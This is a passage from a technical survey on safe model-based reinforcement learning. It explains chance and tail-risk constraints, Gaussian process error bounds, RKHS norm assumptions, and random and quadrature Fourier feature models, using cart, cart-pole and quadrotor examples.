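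(1 − δ)α + δ ≤ α + δ.

With α = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, the guarantee allows an overall failure probability of about 10%, although it may sound like 99.9% safety. That 10% could mean that every possible data set leads to a policy that fails in a tenth of its episodes, or that a tenth of the data sets lead to a policy that always fails, and the user may care which.

The two parameters also add up differently over training. Lew and colleagues construct error bounds that hold simultaneously at every stage of learning, so δ counts only once, whereas noise adds a risk of α in each episode. By Boole's inequality, the chance of any failure in N episodes is then at most Nα + δ. For 10 episodes with α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 0.15. If each episode needed a new error bound with its own δ, the limit would be N(α + δ), or 0.6.

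### Limits on expected cost

The inner statement can be a bound on expected cost instead of a chance constraint. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the learner executes keeps the expected total cost of an episode below a limit, as in a CMDP. Any single episode may still exceed the limit.

Suppose the cost is 1 at each unsafe step and 0 otherwise. The total V is then the number of violations in an episode, and the constraint is E[V] ≤ b for some limit b. With b = 2 and 200 steps per episode, one policy could be unsafe for two steps in every episode. Another could be unsafe for all 200 steps in 1% of episodes and never in the rest. Both average two violations, but the first fails in every episode and the second in only 1% of them. Peng and colleagues say that the probability of violation under an expected-cost constraint is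 roughly 50%. That would be about right if the total cost varied symmetrically around the limit, but the two policies show that it need not.

An expected count does limit the probability of failure if b is small enough. Markov's inequality states that a quantity which is never negative satisfies Pr(V ≥ a) ≤ E[V]/a. Setting a = 1 gives

Pr(at least one violation) ≤ E[V].

A limit of b = α therefore implies the joint constraint, while a limit of 1 or more implies nothing about it. The expected count is the sum of the per-step probabilities, so this is Boole's inequality again, which is how Wachi and colleagues prove the result. The bound is just as conservative when failures cluster.

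Conversely, a policy that satisfies the joint constraint has an expected count of at most αT, since a failed episode contains at most T violations. For 200 steps and α = 0.02, an expected count of at most 0.02 guarantees that the joint constraint holds, and an expected count above 4 means that it is violated. Whether the expected-count constraint is stricter or looser than the joint one therefore depends on its limit b. This probably explains why Wachi and colleagues call it a conservative approximation of the joint constraint, while *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the cumulative constraint as more lenient. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) starts from the lenient version, which averages safety over time, and tightens it until it guarantees joint safety up to a chosen horizon.

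Discounting weakens the link further, because a late violation adds little to a discounted sum. Mestres and colleagues calculate that, with a discount factor of 0.99 and 200 steps, a constraint designed for a failure probability of 0.02 guarantees only an upper bound of about 0.064. A smaller cost limit would restore the 0.02 bound. They accept the discounting because it worked better in practice. They train on the expected cost because the joint constraint, which records only whether an episode failed, gives the learner little information and tended to stall learning.

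### Tail risk

A chance constraint does not depend on how far the system goes past the limit. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does. At level α, it is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes, or for a cost Z,

CVaR_α(Z) = the minimum over z of z + E[max(Z − z, 0)]/α.

Let Z be the largest value of −c(x(k)) in an episode, which is positive exactly when the episode contains a violation. Requiring CVaR_α(Z) ≤ 0 implies the joint constraint, because if more than a fraction α of episodes had a positive Z, the average over the worst fraction α would be positive too. The CVaR requirement is stricter than the joint constraint, because a few large violations can make this average positive even when most of the episodes in it narrowly stay safe.

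CVaR and the failure probability can also rank policies in opposite orders. For the two policies that average two violations per episode, the CVaR of V at level 0.02 is 2 for the policy that fails in every episode and 100 for the one that fails in 1% of them. CVaR gives the better ranking if a brief violation does little harm and a long one destroys the robot, but the failure probability is better if any violation is a crash. CVaR is harder to estimate, since at this level only one episode in 50 falls in the tail.

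### Why α cannot be zero

With α = 0, the per-step, joint and training-long constraints would be the same, because failure probabilities of zero add up to zero over any number of steps. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies problems of this type, where constraints must hold with probability one even during training. These problems are unsolvable if the noise is normally distributed, because no margin covers every disturbance. A cart that aims six standard deviations short of the wall still hits it with a probability of about one in a billion per step. A Gaussian process posterior causes the same difficulty because it assigns some probability to residuals of any size.

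Lew and colleagues assume that disturbances are bounded, which is presumably true of real disturbances, although not of normally distributed ones. They plan trajectories that are safe for every disturbance within the bound and every model in their confidence set. Noise alone then cannot cause a failure, so the failure probability comes entirely from the chance that the confidence set does not contain the true dynamics. They therefore do not have to divide α among the time steps, and their guarantee can cover a task of unknown length. However, the guarantee depends on the disturbance bound being correct, and a single gust beyond the bound could cause a violation that the stated probability does not include.

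## Gaussian process models of the residual and their error bounds

Twenty-five trials of the cart from position 0.5 provide evidence about the push at 0.9 only under some assumption about how quickly the push can change along the track. In a Gaussian process (GP), that assumption lies in the *kernel*, a function k(x, x′) that gives the covariance between the residual's values at two inputs before any data arrive. A popular choice is the squared exponential kernel,

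k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)).

The prior standard deviation s determines how large the residual is likely to be. The length-scale ℓ determines how far apart two inputs can be before their residuals become unrelated. Matérn kernels, another common family, have an additional parameter that allows rougher functions.

### Regression on the residual

After N transitions, let z_i be the state and action at transition i, and let y_i be the observed residual, which is the state the system reached minus the nominal prediction. K is the N × N matrix with entries k(z_i, z_j), and k(z) is the column of N values k(z_i, z) that relate a new input z to the data. If the process noise has variance σ_ε², the GP's prediction of the residual at z has mean and variance

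μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ (K + σ_ε² I)⁻¹ y

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + σ_ε² I)⁻¹ k(z).

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed residuals. Adding σ_ε² to the diagonal of K keeps the mean from fitting every noisy observation exactly. The variance is the prior variance k(z, z) minus the part that the data account for.

Suppose the 25 residuals observed at 0.5 average 0.03 and s is 0.1. The table gives the prediction at 0.9 for four length-scales.

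| Length-scale ℓ | Prior correlation of d(0.5) and d(0.9) | Mean at 0.9 | Standard deviation at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.004 | 0.099 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.022 | 0.069 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.028 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.029 | 0.020 |

The trials barely reduce the learner's uncertainty about the push at 0.9 with the shortest length-scale, but reduce it by a factor of five with the longest. At 0.5, all four kernels give a mean of 0.030 and a standard deviation of 0.004, so we cannot tell from the trials which row is right.

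Some methods, including *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fit the GP to the next state instead of the residual and use the nominal model as the GP's prior mean. The regression formula then subtracts the nominal prediction from every observation, smooths the remainder and adds the nominal prediction back. The resulting prediction is f̂(z) + μ(z), the same as fitting the GP to the residual would give.

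A GP predicts a single number, so learners usually fit a separate GP for each state coordinate. The cart-pole needs four GPs, each with five inputs (the four state variables and the force). Treating the coordinates as independent discards some information, since a wrong pole mass affects the acceleration of both the pole and the cart. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of GPs by restricting the unknown part of the dynamics to certain directions of the state space.

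### Why the standard deviation is not yet a guarantee

The interval μ ± 2σ may not contain the true residual 95% of the time, partly because the formula for σ² does not include the observed residuals y. For a given kernel, σ depends only on where the learner has collected data. If the true residual varies far more than the kernel allows, the predictions will be badly wrong, but σ will be just as small as if they had been perfect.

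A 95% interval at each input would be too weak in any case. A controller can exploit model errors at any input, so it needs an error bound that holds at all inputs simultaneously. The bound must also remain valid when the inputs depend on past noise, because the cart's next position includes the noise from its last move and the learner uses noisy measurements to choose where to go next.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, made these requirements an assumption. They call a model well calibrated if some multiplier β exists such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model's error is at most βσ at every state and action, however many observations it has. Their safety proof works for any well-calibrated model, GP or not. But the controller needs a specific value of β, which the assumption does not provide.

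### The uniform bound

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, derived such a number for a simpler problem, in which a program chooses repeatedly from a continuous range of options and receives a noisy reward each time. Applied to the residual, their result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|d(z) − μ(z)| ≤ βσ(z) for every input z and every number of observations N,

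where β = B + √(2(Γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

The error of the mean prediction has two parts. The first comes from estimating the residual between data points. It would remain even if the observations were noise-free, and it is at most Bσ(z). The second comes from noise in the observations, and the square-root term bounds it.

**The norm bound B.** The functions that one can build by adding up copies of the kernel centred at different inputs, together with the limits of such sums, form the kernel's *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS). A function g(x) = Σ a_i k(x, x_i) in this space has a norm ‖g‖, defined by

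‖g‖² = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j).

The theorem assumes that the residual belongs to this space and that the user knows a number B with ‖d‖ ≤ B. The assumption limits both the size of the residual and how much it can change between two inputs:

|d(x)| ≤ B √k(x, x)

|d(x) − d(x′)| ≤ B √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

For the cart with s = 0.1, ℓ = 0.5 and B = 1, the push is at most 0.1, and its values at 0.5 and 0.9 differ by at most 0.074.

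The **information gain Γ** is the most that N observations can reduce uncertainty under the given kernel. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) defines it as the largest value of ½ ln det(I + K/σ_ε²) over all choices of the N inputs (up to notation). With s = 0.1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.02, one trial of the cart yields ½ ln 26 ≈ 1.6. Twenty-five trials from the same position yield only 3.2, because the later ones mostly repeat the first. Twenty-five trials from positions far enough apart for their residuals to be unrelated would yield 41. Smooth kernels keep Γ small because the observations provide overlapping information. For the squared exponential kernel with D inputs, Γ grows no faster than a multiple of (ln N)^(D+1). This bound grows slowly for the one-dimensional cart but faster for a cart-pole with five inputs.

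**The confidence parameter δ.** The bound holds for every N at once, so δ limits the probability that it fails at any point in training. Reducing δ increases β only slightly. With B = 1 and Γ = 10, going from δ = 0.01 to 0.0001 raises β from 6.6 to 7.4. If there are several state coordinates, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces 1/δ with the number of coordinates divided by δ. For four coordinates at δ = 0.01, this raises β from 6.6 to 6.8.

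The theorem also requires *sub-Gaussian* noise, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The original formula multiplies the square root by a constant R for the size of the noise. The version above has no R because it assumes that the GP formulas use the true noise variance. If the real noise had twice the standard deviation that the GP assumes, the square-root term would have to double.

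A multiplier of 6.6 is larger than the usual 2 but much smaller than the earlier bound gives. The bound that Chowdhury and Gopalan set out to replace was √(2B² + 300 Γ ln³(N/δ)), which is about 1,500 with the same values and 100 observations.

### One step of the cart

Suppose the cart is at x = 0.8 and the wall is at x = 1. At the cart's position, its model predicts a push of μ = 0.05 towards the wall, with standard deviation σ = 0.03. The process noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, and α is 0.02 for a single step.

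A controller that treats the model error as normally distributed adds the two variances. The combined standard deviation is √(0.03² + 0.02²) = 0.036, and the safety margin is 2.05 times this, or 0.074. The largest command it permits is

u = 1 − 0.8 − 0.05 − 0.074 = 0.076.

With B = 1, Γ = 10 and δ = 0.01, β is 1 + √(2 × 15.6) = 6.6. The uniform bound then allows for a model error of 6.6 × 0.03 = 0.198, and the process noise requires its own margin of 0.041. The largest permitted command is

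u = 1 − 0.8 − 0.05 − 0.198 − 0.041 = −0.089.

By this bound, the cart must retreat by at least 0.089. In the first calculation, the 2% failure probability is an average over the GP's posterior distribution of residuals. If the actual push at 0.8 is 0.11, two standard deviations above the mean, a command of 0.076 takes the cart past the wall 24% of the time, and this risk recurs on every visit until the model improves. In the second calculation, the failure probability is at most 2% for every residual that satisfies the assumptions, except for the 1% of training datasets on which the error bound fails.

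The retreat need not last long. Two more trials from 0.8 would reduce σ there to 0.013. If μ and β stayed the same, the cart could then move forward by 0.025. In this example the push depends only on position, so the cart can collect those observations while retreating.

The error bound can also be looser than the limit implied by its own assumption. With the table's prior standard deviation of 0.1, B = 1 already implies that the push never exceeds 0.1. A controller that ignored all its data and relied on this limit could move forward by 0.059. A controller should therefore use whichever of the two is tighter at each input. Chowdhury and Gopalan instead scale the kernel to a prior variance of at most 1. If that variance is 1, then B = 1 permits pushes as long as the track, so the limit doesn't help near the wall.

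All of this concerns predictions one step ahead. When a controller plans more than one step ahead, each prediction becomes an input to the next, and the errors build up.

### Treating the residual as a random draw

Chowdhury and Gopalan treat the function they learn as fixed but unknown, and describe the GP prior as only an aid to designing the algorithm. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, instead assume that the unknown function is a random draw from the GP and that the measurement noise is normally distributed. The probability in their error bound is therefore over both the function and the noise.

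They object that B and Γ are very hard to calculate and that the RKHS is an unnecessarily small space. For the squared exponential kernel, it contains only *analytic* functions. These have no kinks, and their values on any short stretch of track determine their values everywhere else, so the RKHS excludes a track that is level up to 0.7 and then starts to slope. However, random draws from the same GP can approximate any continuous function.

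The bound starts from a grid with spacing τ. At each grid point, the posterior error is normally distributed, so Boole's inequality over M grid points gives a multiplier of √(2 ln(M/δ)) on the posterior standard deviation σ. The bound also includes a correction for the small changes in the residual, the mean and σ that can occur between grid points.

On a track of length 1 with δ = 0.01, a spacing of 0.001 gives a multiplier of 4.8, which is smaller than 6.6. However, for the 25 trials at 0.5 and a length-scale of 0.5, the paper's formulas also give a correction of about 0.6, more than half the track. A spacing of 10⁻⁷ reduces the correction to 0.008 but raises the multiplier to 6.4, so the margin is about as wide as the fixed-function one.

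The bound's main advantage is that every term can be computed. The user must supply a *Lipschitz constant* for the residual, a limit on how steeply it can change, and Lederer and colleagues say that simple physical models often provide one. If not, they derive one from the GP prior, which adds a further failure probability. However, the theorem covers one data set at a time, so a learner that refits its model after each episode must divide δ among the refits. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2021) later added an analysis of how the training data affect σ, which largely determines the size of the bound.

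The two views rest on incompatible assumptions. Prajapat and colleagues note that a function drawn from a GP lies outside the kernel's RKHS with probability one. If the residual were such a draw, no finite B would bound its RKHS norm. Assuming a finite norm restricts the residual to a set of functions to which the prior gives probability zero.

For a particular robot, the fixed-function view seems more natural, since the robot has one residual and only the noise varies from trial to trial. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, argue that robust control needs this version. The Bayesian version makes sense if the prior describes a real population, such as robots from one production line, but engineers usually choose the prior's kernel for convenience.

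### A bound computed from the data

Before 2021, control researchers who cited the fixed-function bound rarely used its value of β. Fiedler and colleagues list several papers, including the 2017 one by Berkenkamp and colleagues, that used an ad hoc constant instead. Such a constant may work in practice, but the safety guarantee no longer follows from the theorem. Part of the difficulty was that published results give the rate at which Γ grows with N, whereas a controller needs the value of Γ for the data it has.

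Fiedler and colleagues avoid Γ altogether. A controller needs the bound only after the data have arrived, so it can use the inputs that the learner really visited instead of the most informative ones imaginable. In the units used here, their multiplier is

β = B + √(ln det(I + K/σ_ε²) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

The proof is almost the same as the original but stops before the step that introduces Γ. For the 25 trials from 0.5, with B = 1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives β = 5.0. With that multiplier and σ still 0.03, the cart at 0.8 would have to retreat by 0.04 instead of 0.089.

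Tests of the bound used 50 randomly generated functions, with 10,000 data sets of 50 noisy observations for each function. With the right kernel, β ranged from 4.2 for δ = 0.1 to about 5.0 for δ = 0.0001, and the band contained the entire function every time. A δ of 0.1 would have allowed up to 1,000 failures per function, so the bound is still cautious.

They also used it in an existing model predictive controller for a simulated mass on a spring with an unknown friction-like force. With 100 measurements, the learned bound restricted the controller far less than the fixed range originally assumed for the force. In both experiments the functions had known RKHS norms, so B was correct by construction.

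### Wrong and fitted kernels

In practice, nobody knows the right kernel. Fiedler and colleagues show that a length-scale that is too short does much less harm than one that is too long. For the squared exponential kernel, the RKHS for a shorter length-scale contains the RKHS for every longer one, so a function that satisfies the assumption for the true length-scale also belongs to the RKHS for any shorter one. However, a shorter length-scale makes σ larger away from the data.

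The paper states this result with the bound unchanged, which is correct only if B also limits the norm under the shorter length-scale, where the norm is generally larger. If a residual equals 0.1 at inputs 0.5 and 0.9, its smallest possible norm is 1.08 for ℓ = 0.5 and 1.33 for ℓ = 0.2. Changing ℓ from 0.5 to 0.2 can multiply the norm by up to 1.6 with one input and by up to 9.9 with the five inputs of a cart-pole. In the paper's experiment with these two length-scales, the band still contained every function, probably because the bound was larger than necessary.

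Too long a length-scale did cause failures. When the true functions had a length-scale of 0.2 and the GP used 0.5, the bound failed more often than δ allows for a considerable number of the 50 functions:

| δ | β (average) | Functions for which the bound failed too often |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 4.16 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 4.41 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 4.64 | 13 |

Making the allowed failure probability δ a thousand times smaller widens the error band by only 20%. This is enough if the assumptions hold, but it adds little protection against an error in the kernel, so guarantees with a very small δ are the least trustworthy.

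These failures appeared with only one method of generating test functions. When Fiedler and colleagues used the more common method, random sums of kernels, they found no functions for which the bound failed too often. A simulation may therefore confirm a bound only because it left out the difficult functions.

The paper also proves a version of the bound that allows for a wrong kernel, provided that it differs from the true kernel by no more than a known amount at any pair of inputs. In the test with the long length-scale, this bound contained every function, but the band was about 95 wide on average. One of the functions that the paper plots has a norm of 2, which alone would confine it to a band of width 4 under a kernel with prior variance 1. The paper understates the problem when it describes the result as showing "some conservatism".

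Most learners fit the length-scale, s and the noise variance to the same data they use for the predictions. The usual procedure, evidence maximisation, selects the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) fit their kernel this way in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*. Their method has a provable lower bound on safety, which they say holds once the model is properly calibrated.

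The theorems of Chowdhury and Gopalan and of Fiedler and colleagues require a kernel that is given beforehand, so they do not directly apply to a fitted one. In the 25 trials from 0.5, for example, all the inputs are identical, so the data are equally probable under every length-scale and evidence maximisation cannot choose between 0.2 and 2. Yet the choice changes σ at 0.9 from 0.099 to 0.020. A real learner would have more varied data, but early in training they usually come from a small region around the starting state, where the residual may be unusually smooth.

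*Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) addresses this gap and warns that smoothness assumptions taken from the wrong kernel can make an error bound too tight. A simpler precaution is to use a length-scale well below the fitted one and raise B to match, though the user must choose how far below.

### Where B comes from

An engineer may know the mass of a cart to within a third, or the strongest wind a drone will meet, but neither gives a bound on the residual's norm in a function space. Even exact limits on the residual's size and slope would not give B, because a function with small values and gentle slopes can still have fine ripples that make its norm large. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently derive B from typical engineering knowledge.

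The value of B can also be interpreted only with respect to a particular kernel. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, calculate the norm of sin(2πx) under three Matérn kernels of increasing smoothness and get 4.5, 21 and 65. Methods for safe control still assume that B is known. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) assumes a known bound for each state coordinate, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes a single known bound for all coordinates.

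Guessing B too low or too high causes problems, as Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) show in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*. Their learner adjusts a controller's parameters and must never try a setting whose reward falls below a threshold. They compare it with SafeOpt, an established algorithm that takes B as given. On a test function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings when B was 1. When B was 25, it stayed safe but explored too cautiously to find the best setting in the trials it had.

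A finite set of noise-free observations gives only a lower limit on the true function's norm. This limit can be calculated as the norm of the smoothest function that passes through the observations. The true norm may be larger because the true function can do anything between them, such as rise to a sharp peak. The data can therefore show that a proposed B is too small, but showing that B is large enough requires a further assumption.

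Tokmak and colleagues generate a thousand random functions that fit the observations, compute their norms and use a value near the top of the range as an estimate of the true norm. They assume that the true norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. Under this assumption, they prove that the estimate is large enough with a chosen probability, and that the resulting learner is safe. In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate was too small for two of them, when up to 10% was permitted. In 30 trials on a real pendulum, the controller improved and no trial was unsafe.

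The test functions were random sums of kernels, much like those the method generates, so the key assumption was close to true. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption in effect imposes a prior on the unknown function, which makes the setting Bayesian. Their method replaces a guess at B with a guess at what typical functions look like. The second guess is probably easier to make sensibly, and the estimate tightens as data arrive.

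Wenzel and colleagues assume instead that the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, without having to know by how much. They fit the smoothest interpolating function on finer and finer grids and record how its norm rises. Under their assumption, the gap to the true norm shrinks at least as fast as a power of the grid spacing, so they can fit a curve to the recorded norms and extrapolate. For sin(2πx) with the middle kernel, the true norm is 21.19. One version of the method gave an estimate that was slightly too low but matched to two decimals. A second version, designed to give an upper limit, returned 21.29. In all but one of the cases where they could calculate the true norm, the second version's result was at least as large as the true norm, to the digits reported. The exception was sin(2πx) with the least smooth kernel, for which it returned 4.49873 against a true norm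 of 4.49880.

The theory describes the limit of an infinitely fine grid, so an estimate from a finite grid is still partly heuristic, as the paper says. A more serious obstacle for residual learning is that the method needs noise-free values on a dense grid that is safe to sample everywhere. This suits the paper's application, which approximates a controller that a computer can evaluate offline as often as necessary, but the residual of a real cart meets none of these conditions. Grid size is another obstacle. The two-dimensional tests used up to 81 points in each direction, and the same density over a cart-pole's five inputs would take about 3.5 billion points. The method might still work on a detailed simulator, if the difference between the simulator and the nominal model resembles the true residual.

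Research on the square-root term also continues, and *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* derives a new inequality for the accumulated noise. But improving the square-root term does not remove the need for B.

### Computing cost

Solving the GP equations exactly for N observations takes on the order of N³ operations. Ten episodes of 200 steps give 2,000 observations. A hundred episodes give 20,000, and the calculation then takes a thousand times as long. Computing each value of σ takes about N² further operations. The planner in Zhou and colleagues' 2026 cart-pole experiment simulates 25,000 transitions before every push. With an exact GP and 2,000 observations, the standard deviations alone would take about 10¹¹ operations per coordinate, and the controller would have to finish them within one time step.

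The learner can limit N by keeping only some of its observations. Fiedler and colleagues point out that their bound then applies unchanged, as long as the learner does not refit the kernel. Other approximations, such as replacing the kernel with a fixed list of features, add their own error, which the safety margin must also cover.

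## Feature-based and neural models of the residual

Predictions from an exact GP become slower as observations accumulate. Feature-based models avoid this by summarising the observations in a fixed number P of weights, so a prediction takes the same time after a hundred episodes as after one. Neural networks also have a fixed number of weights, and they can learn the features themselves. Both are fast enough to use inside a planner, but their uncertainty estimates tend to be too small, which is dangerous if the safety margin depends on them.

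### Random Fourier features

The squared exponential kernel (with s = 1) is an average of cosines. If θ is a random frequency, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1/ℓ, the kernel equals the expected value of cos(θ(x − x′)). An average over a finite sample of frequencies approximates it. The learner draws P/2 frequencies once, keeps them, and computes P features for each input:

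φ(x) = √(2/P) [sin θ₁x, cos θ₁x, ..., sin θ_{P/2}x, cos θ_{P/2}x].

The product φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) is then the sample average of the cosines. *Trigonometric Quadrature Fourier Features for Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* (Li, Balakirsky and Mak, 2023) credits the idea to Rahimi and Recht (2007) and describes 100 to 1,000 features as typical.

The model of the residual is d(z) = ωᵀφ(z), a weighted sum of fixed waves, and the learner has to find only the weights ω. It uses *ridge regression*, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty λ‖ω‖² on large weights. With φ_i for the features of transition i and y_i for the observed residual, the solution is

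A = λI + Σ_i φ_i φ_iᵀ

ω = A⁻¹ Σ_i φ_i y_i.

Each new transition adds one term to each sum, and the learner can then discard the transition. The weights have a P × P covariance matrix, σ_ε² A⁻¹, and the variance of the prediction at z is σ_ε² φ(z)ᵀA⁻¹φ(z). If λ = σ_ε²/s², these formulas give exactly the mean and variance of a GP with the kernel s²φ(x)ᵀφ(x′), so the only approximation is in the kernel.

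In *Random Features Approximation for Control-Affine Systems*, Kazemian, Sattar and Dean (2024) report that fitting takes NP² operations, compared with N³ for the exact kernel method. The table gives rough operation counts for one state coordinate, ignoring constant factors.

| Calculation | Exact GP | 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to 2,000 observations | 8 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁷ |
| Fit to 20,000 observations | 8 × 10¹² | 2 × 10⁸ |
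| One standard deviation, 2,000 observations | 4 × 10⁶ | 10⁴ |
| One standard deviation, 20,000 observations | 4 × 10⁸ | 10⁴ |

An update after a 200-step episode takes about 200P² + P³, or three million operations, however many episodes came before.

### Variance starvation

The variance becomes unreliable once there are more observations than features. With P = 2, the model is a single wave of known frequency. Two accurate observations at different positions usually determine its height and phase, and the variance is then close to zero everywhere on the track, including places the cart has never visited. With P = 100, the same happens after about a hundred sufficiently varied observations. The small variance would be correct if the residual were a weighted sum of those 100 features, but they were not chosen to match the residual.

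Random sampling also distorts the kernel. The correlation between two distant positions should be close to zero, but with 100 features it has a typical error of 0.1. Observations at one end of the track therefore slightly reduce the model's uncertainty at the other. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take 10,000 features, and a single P³ calculation would then need 10¹² operations.

A learner with a fixed number of features can become more overconfident as it gathers data. Wang, Gehring and colleagues (2017), in *Batched Large-scale Bayesian Optimization in High-dimensional Spaces*, call this problem *variance starvation*. They drew a function of one variable from a GP and fitted it with 1,000 random features, using observations from only part of the range. The confidence bounds were reasonable with 100 observations, worse with 1,000, and far too narrow outside the observed range with 5,000.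 The exact GP remained properly uncertain there. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the input space into regions and fitting a separate model in each, always with more features than observations.

The 2026 cart-pole learner of Zhou and colleagues has 100 features, so if an episode lasts 200 steps, it has more observations than features after the first episode. They acknowledge that such models usually underestimate variance. They use the weight covariance to guide exploration, but base the safety margin on conformal prediction, which uses past prediction errors.

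### Quadrature features

*Quadrature features* replace the random frequencies with ones chosen by a rule for numerical integration, each with its own weight in the average. Mutný and Krause (2018), in *Efficient High Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Additivity and Quadrature Fourier Features*, show that the error then falls exponentially with the number of features. For one input between 0 and 1, a bound in *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs* (2019) limits the kernel error with m frequencies to

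(1/√2) (e / (4ℓ²m))^m.

With a length-scale of 0.5, ten frequencies give an error below two in a million, whereas ten random frequencies typically give an error of up to about 0.2. With a length-scale of 0.2, the bound for ten frequencies is about 140, which is uninformative because a correlation cannot exceed 1. Bringing the bound below one in ten thousand takes about 25 frequencies. Short length-scales are the cautious choice when the right kernel is unknown, but they need more frequencies and therefore more computation.

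The number of inputs matters even more, because the method needs every combination of frequencies. With ten frequencies for each of the cart-pole's five inputs, there are 100,000 combinations. Mutný and Krause avoid this by assuming that the function is a sum of parts that each depend on only a few inputs. The cart-pole's acceleration error has this form, with one part that depends on the angle and angular velocity and another that depends on the angle and the force, so 200 combinations might be enough. But the engineer must know in advance which inputs each part depends on.

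Quadrature features can also suffer from variance starvation. In an example with 5,000 observations, Li and colleagues found that random features and one standard type of quadrature features both gave intervals that were too narrow where data were sparse. Standard quadrature rules approximate the cosines with polynomials, which fit fast oscillations badly. Li and colleagues use sums of cosines instead and get accurate results over a wider range of length-scales, though the number of features still grows exponentially with the input dimension.

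Zhou and colleagues chose quadrature features for their 2025 learner because random features do not provide reliable confidence bounds. The quadrature features take the state and action together as input, so the action appears inside the sines and cosines. This makes it harder to solve for a safe action, and their 2026 learner went back to random features to separate the action from the state.

### Control-affine features

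By Newton's second law, acceleration is proportional to force. The matrix that converts a robot arm's joint torques into accelerations depends on the arm's pose but not on the torques. The acceleration is therefore control-affine, and if the nominal model is too, so is the residual:

d(x, u) = a(x) + b(x)u.

Over a finite time step, this form is usually an approximation, since the force changes the state during the step. It also depends on the choice of action. A drone's dynamics have this form if the action is thrust but not if it is rotor speed, because thrust rises roughly with the square of rotor speed.

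A state-only residual model cannot correct a wrong actuator gain b, as in the cart-pole example. The 2026 quadrotor's nominal model uses a mass of 0.8 instead of 1.0, so it overstates the effect of thrust by a quarter. Suppose the drone collects its data while hovering, at a thrust of 9.8. If we ignore the wind, a state-only model learns a constant correction of −2.45 to the vertical acceleration, which is right at that thrust. Near a height limit, the controller cuts the thrust to 5 to slow the climb. The corrected model predicts a deceleration of 6.0, but the real drone decelerates at only 4.8 and may overshoot the limit.

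Kazemian and colleagues build features that are linear in the action by giving a(x) and each column of b(x) its own set of random waves. In the stacked version, each set also has its own weights. The compact version, which Zhou and colleagues use, multiplies each set by its action and adds the results, so all the sets share P weights. With four actions, as on the quadrotor, the stacked version has five times as many features and takes about 25 times as much work to fit.

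Sharing the weights forces a(0) to equal b(0), because at x = 0 every sine is 0 and every cosine is 1, so all the sets of waves coincide. For the cart-pole, x = 0 means upright and at rest in the middle of the track, where the true acceleration error of the cart is 0 + 0.314u. The compact model can produce only c(1 + u) for some number c. Its best fit to forces of −5, 0 and 5 still leaves errors of up to about 0.4, compared with 1.57 if nothing is learned. Zhou and colleagues' claim that their features have no intrinsic model error is therefore too strong.

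Even so, control-affine structure helps in experiments. Kazemian and colleagues simulated a double pendulum with a motor at each joint and trained models on 8,859 data points to predict the rate of change of a function used for control. Kernels with control-affine structure predicted better than an ordinary kernel over states and actions. Both versions of the random features approached the kernels' accuracy as the number of features grew, and with few features they trained much faster than the kernels. A controller using the wrong nominal model failed to balance the pendulum, but all the controllers with learned control-affine models succeeded. In the 2026 paper, control-affine features also earned more reward than the same number of ordinary random features on both the cart-pole and the quadrotor.

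The learner still needs to try different actions in similar states. If the cart is always pushed with a force of 5 when upright, an observed error of 1.57 is consistent with a = 1.57 and b = 0, or with a = 0 and b = 0.314. These predict errors of 1.57 and −1.57, respectively, for a force of −5. If a policy always chooses the same action in a given state, the prior determines how the learner divides the error between a and b.

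### Convexity and solve times

To keep the system safe, the controller looks for the action that is closest to the planner's proposal and satisfies a condition on the predicted next state. If the prediction is linear in the action and the function that defines the safe set is concave, as it is for the cart-pole, the permitted actions form a convex set. For a single force, this set is one interval, and a solver can reliably find the point nearest the proposal. If the action appears inside a sine, the predicted velocity may rise and fall as the force increases. The permitted forces can then form several intervals, and a solver that starts in one may miss a force in another that is closer to the proposal.

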